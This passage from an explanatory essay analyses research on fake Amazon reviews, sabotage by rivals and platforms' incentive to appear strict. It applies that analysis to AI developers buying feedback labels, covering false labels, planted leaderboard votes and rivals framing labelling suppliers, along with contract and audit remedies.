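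With these estimates, the researchers simulated the market with and without fake reviews, letting sellers change their prices. Fake reviews raised unit sales by 25.4% for products whose sellers bought them and lowered unit sales by 4.1% for honest sellers' products. In the 2025 version, the figures are 27.2% and 4.4%, according to UCLA Anderson Review's *How Fake Customer Reviews on Amazon Distort Markets*. The typical cheating seller charged 23 cents more, and the typical honest seller cut its price by 6 cents to compete.

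The draft's detailed results separate the two effects. Welfare here means the value that shoppers get from their purchases, minus what they pay.

| | Shoppers' welfare | Amazon's revenue |
|---|---|---|
| No fakes, and shoppers trust ratings | Baseline | Baseline |
| Fakes, but shoppers trust ratings | −0.8% | +0.7% |
| No fakes, but shoppers distrust ratings | +0.2% | −1.7% |
| Fakes, and shoppers distrust ratings | −0.7% | −1.0% |

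Mistrust by itself slightly helps shoppers, because sellers who can't stand out through ratings have to compete on price. The total loss is small compared with the loss in the experiment by Akesson and colleagues, where fakes cost shoppers 12 cents per dollar. That experiment inflated ratings by far more and kept prices fixed.

One weakness of the model is that it treats changes in a product's rating over time as mostly unrelated to other changes in demand, even though sellers who bought fake reviews often advertised more at the same time.

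Gandhi and colleagues also simulated sabotage by giving each cheating seller's closest competitor one fake negative review, and compared the result with one fake positive review for the seller's own product. The negative review typically cost $26.48 and earned the attacker $5.21 in four weeks, about a fifth of its cost. The positive review cost $11.70 and earned $55.15 over the same period, nearly five times its cost.

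Sabotage looked more effective in the earlier arithmetic, because a one-star review moved a good rating nearly six times as far as a five-star one. It did worse in the simulation partly because an attacker on Amazon wins only some of the customers its competitor loses. The competitors also had more reviews, typically 274 compared with 77, so one more review changed their ratings less.

### Why a site might prefer to look strict

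Suppose Amazon starts from the bottom row of the table, where there are fake reviews and shoppers are suspicious. If it removed the fakes and shoppers knew it, its revenue would rise by about 1.0%. If it removed them quietly and shoppers stayed suspicious, revenue would fall by 0.8%, because products that had sold well on false praise would lose sales and honestly reviewed ones would gain little trust. Revenue would rise most, by about 1.7%, if Amazon left the fakes and convinced shoppers that there were none.

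The text of the 2024 draft states that Amazon would lose slightly by eliminating both fake reviews and distrust, but its table shows the 1.0% gain. The 2025 version concludes that fake reviews ultimately harm the platform, which is consistent with the table. Either way, a site gains more from appearing to enforce its rules than from enforcing them, at least until shoppers notice that highly rated products keep disappointing them.

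Survey evidence also suggests that review sites gain trust by policing fakes visibly. Emory Business' *How to Fight Fakery and Build Consumer Trust* (2023) reports that researchers compared five ways review sites try to earn trust, and found that monitoring for fakes and clearly announcing it worked best. In INFORMS's *New Research Says Displaying Fake Reviews Increases Consumer Trust in Review Platforms* (2019), 80% of the people surveyed agreed that they trust a site more if it displays the fakes it finds. The headline incorrectly describes this as an 80% increase in trust.

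Harsh punishment isn't always good for customers either. When Gandhi and colleagues simulated deleting every product that had bought fake reviews, shoppers ended up worse off. Honest sellers faced less competition, so they raised prices by 1.5% and their profits grew by around 15%.

### Who gains from looking strict in AI

Unlike Amazon, an AI developer uses the feedback itself, so false labels make its own model worse. Customers judge the model by its answers rather than by what they have heard about its annotators, so the developer gets the full benefit of removing false labels even if it does so quietly. It may want to hide the incident from customers and investors, but it has no reason to leave the labels in place.

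A labelling firm sells the labels and someone else trains on them. Suppose it sells 200,000 labels at $10 each and keeps about $667,000, a third of the revenue, after paying annotators. If 1% of the labels are false, withholding them would lose the firm $20,000 in sales, and the checks needed to find them might cost another $50,000. Giving up that $70,000 is worthwhile only if it reduces the chance of losing the contract by more than ten percentage points. If the developer never tests the labels, the firm has little reason to do so, though it would still benefit from advertising strict quality control.

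The developer can change this by having a second supplier check a sample of the feedback and holding back part of the payment until it has the results. If the contract also required the firm to report suspected fraud promptly, and set a smaller penalty for fraud it reported itself, the firm would be less tempted to hide fraud.

A voting leaderboard also escapes most of the direct harm from false votes, which falls on the developers whose models are pushed down and on people who choose a model by its rank. The site gains from announcing checks because it needs visitors to believe the ranking, but outsiders can't see how many false votes get through. A developer that trains on its votes should therefore ask for evidence of how many planted votes the checks catch, instead of relying on a description of the checks.

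### When a rival triggers the punishment

Every penalty gives competitors a reason to get one another punished. In 2014 a man in Nanjing had an accomplice place about 1,500 orders with a competing shop on Taobao, a Chinese shopping site. Taobao mistakenly concluded that the shop was inflating its own sales, and lowered the shop's search ranking for several days. The shop lost more than 100,000 yuan (about $16,000). The courts convicted both men of sabotaging a business's operations and gave them suspended prison sentences.

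The Chinese name for this tactic translates as "reverse click-farming". China's revised Anti-Unfair Competition Law, in force since October 2025, specifically forbids businesses from abusing a platform's rules by targeting others with false orders, false reviews or malicious returns.

Framing a competitor with fake reviews works because the fakes are easy to find. Unlike ordinary sabotage, it fails if the site doesn't catch them. Better detection of suspicious reviews therefore makes framing easier unless the site can also tell who arranged them. A business that bought its own fakes may say that a competitor framed it, and a site that always believes this excuse won't deter anyone from buying fakes.

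For an AI developer, the main danger is blacklisting suppliers. Suppose three labelling firms each provide a third of 200,000 labels, and a rival plants 500 obviously false ones in one firm's work. If the developer drops the firm and discards all its labels, it loses about 66,000 honest labels, or 132 for each false one. If the false labels had instead been random reversals that nobody caught, the developer would have needed only about four extra labels to offset each one. The two remaining firms could also raise their prices, as the honest sellers did in the Amazon simulation.

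A rival gains much less by framing a single crowd annotator, because the developer can hire another for perhaps $20. Scarce experts are a more attractive target. If only ten annotators know a rare programming language and a rival gets five of them banned, the developer loses half its capacity in that language.

The developer can delete the 500 suspect labels immediately, since replacing them costs only $5,000, and decide about the firm later. Suppose dropping a corrupt firm would save $1 million in future damage, and dropping an innocent one would waste $660,000 worth of honest labels. The developer should end the contract only if it thinks the firm is at least 40% likely to be guilty. A batch of crude false labels is weak evidence of guilt, because a firm that wanted to cheat would have little reason to make them so obvious.

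Better evidence against a supplier would be a payment from a competitor, false labels from several unconnected teams, or managers who ignored earlier warnings. Accusations from another labelling firm need particular care, since the accuser may win the contract. Whether or not a supplier was framed, the developer can also penalise it for things it controls, such as failing to record who produced each label, because a rival that can plant false labels can't easily make the supplier keep bad records.
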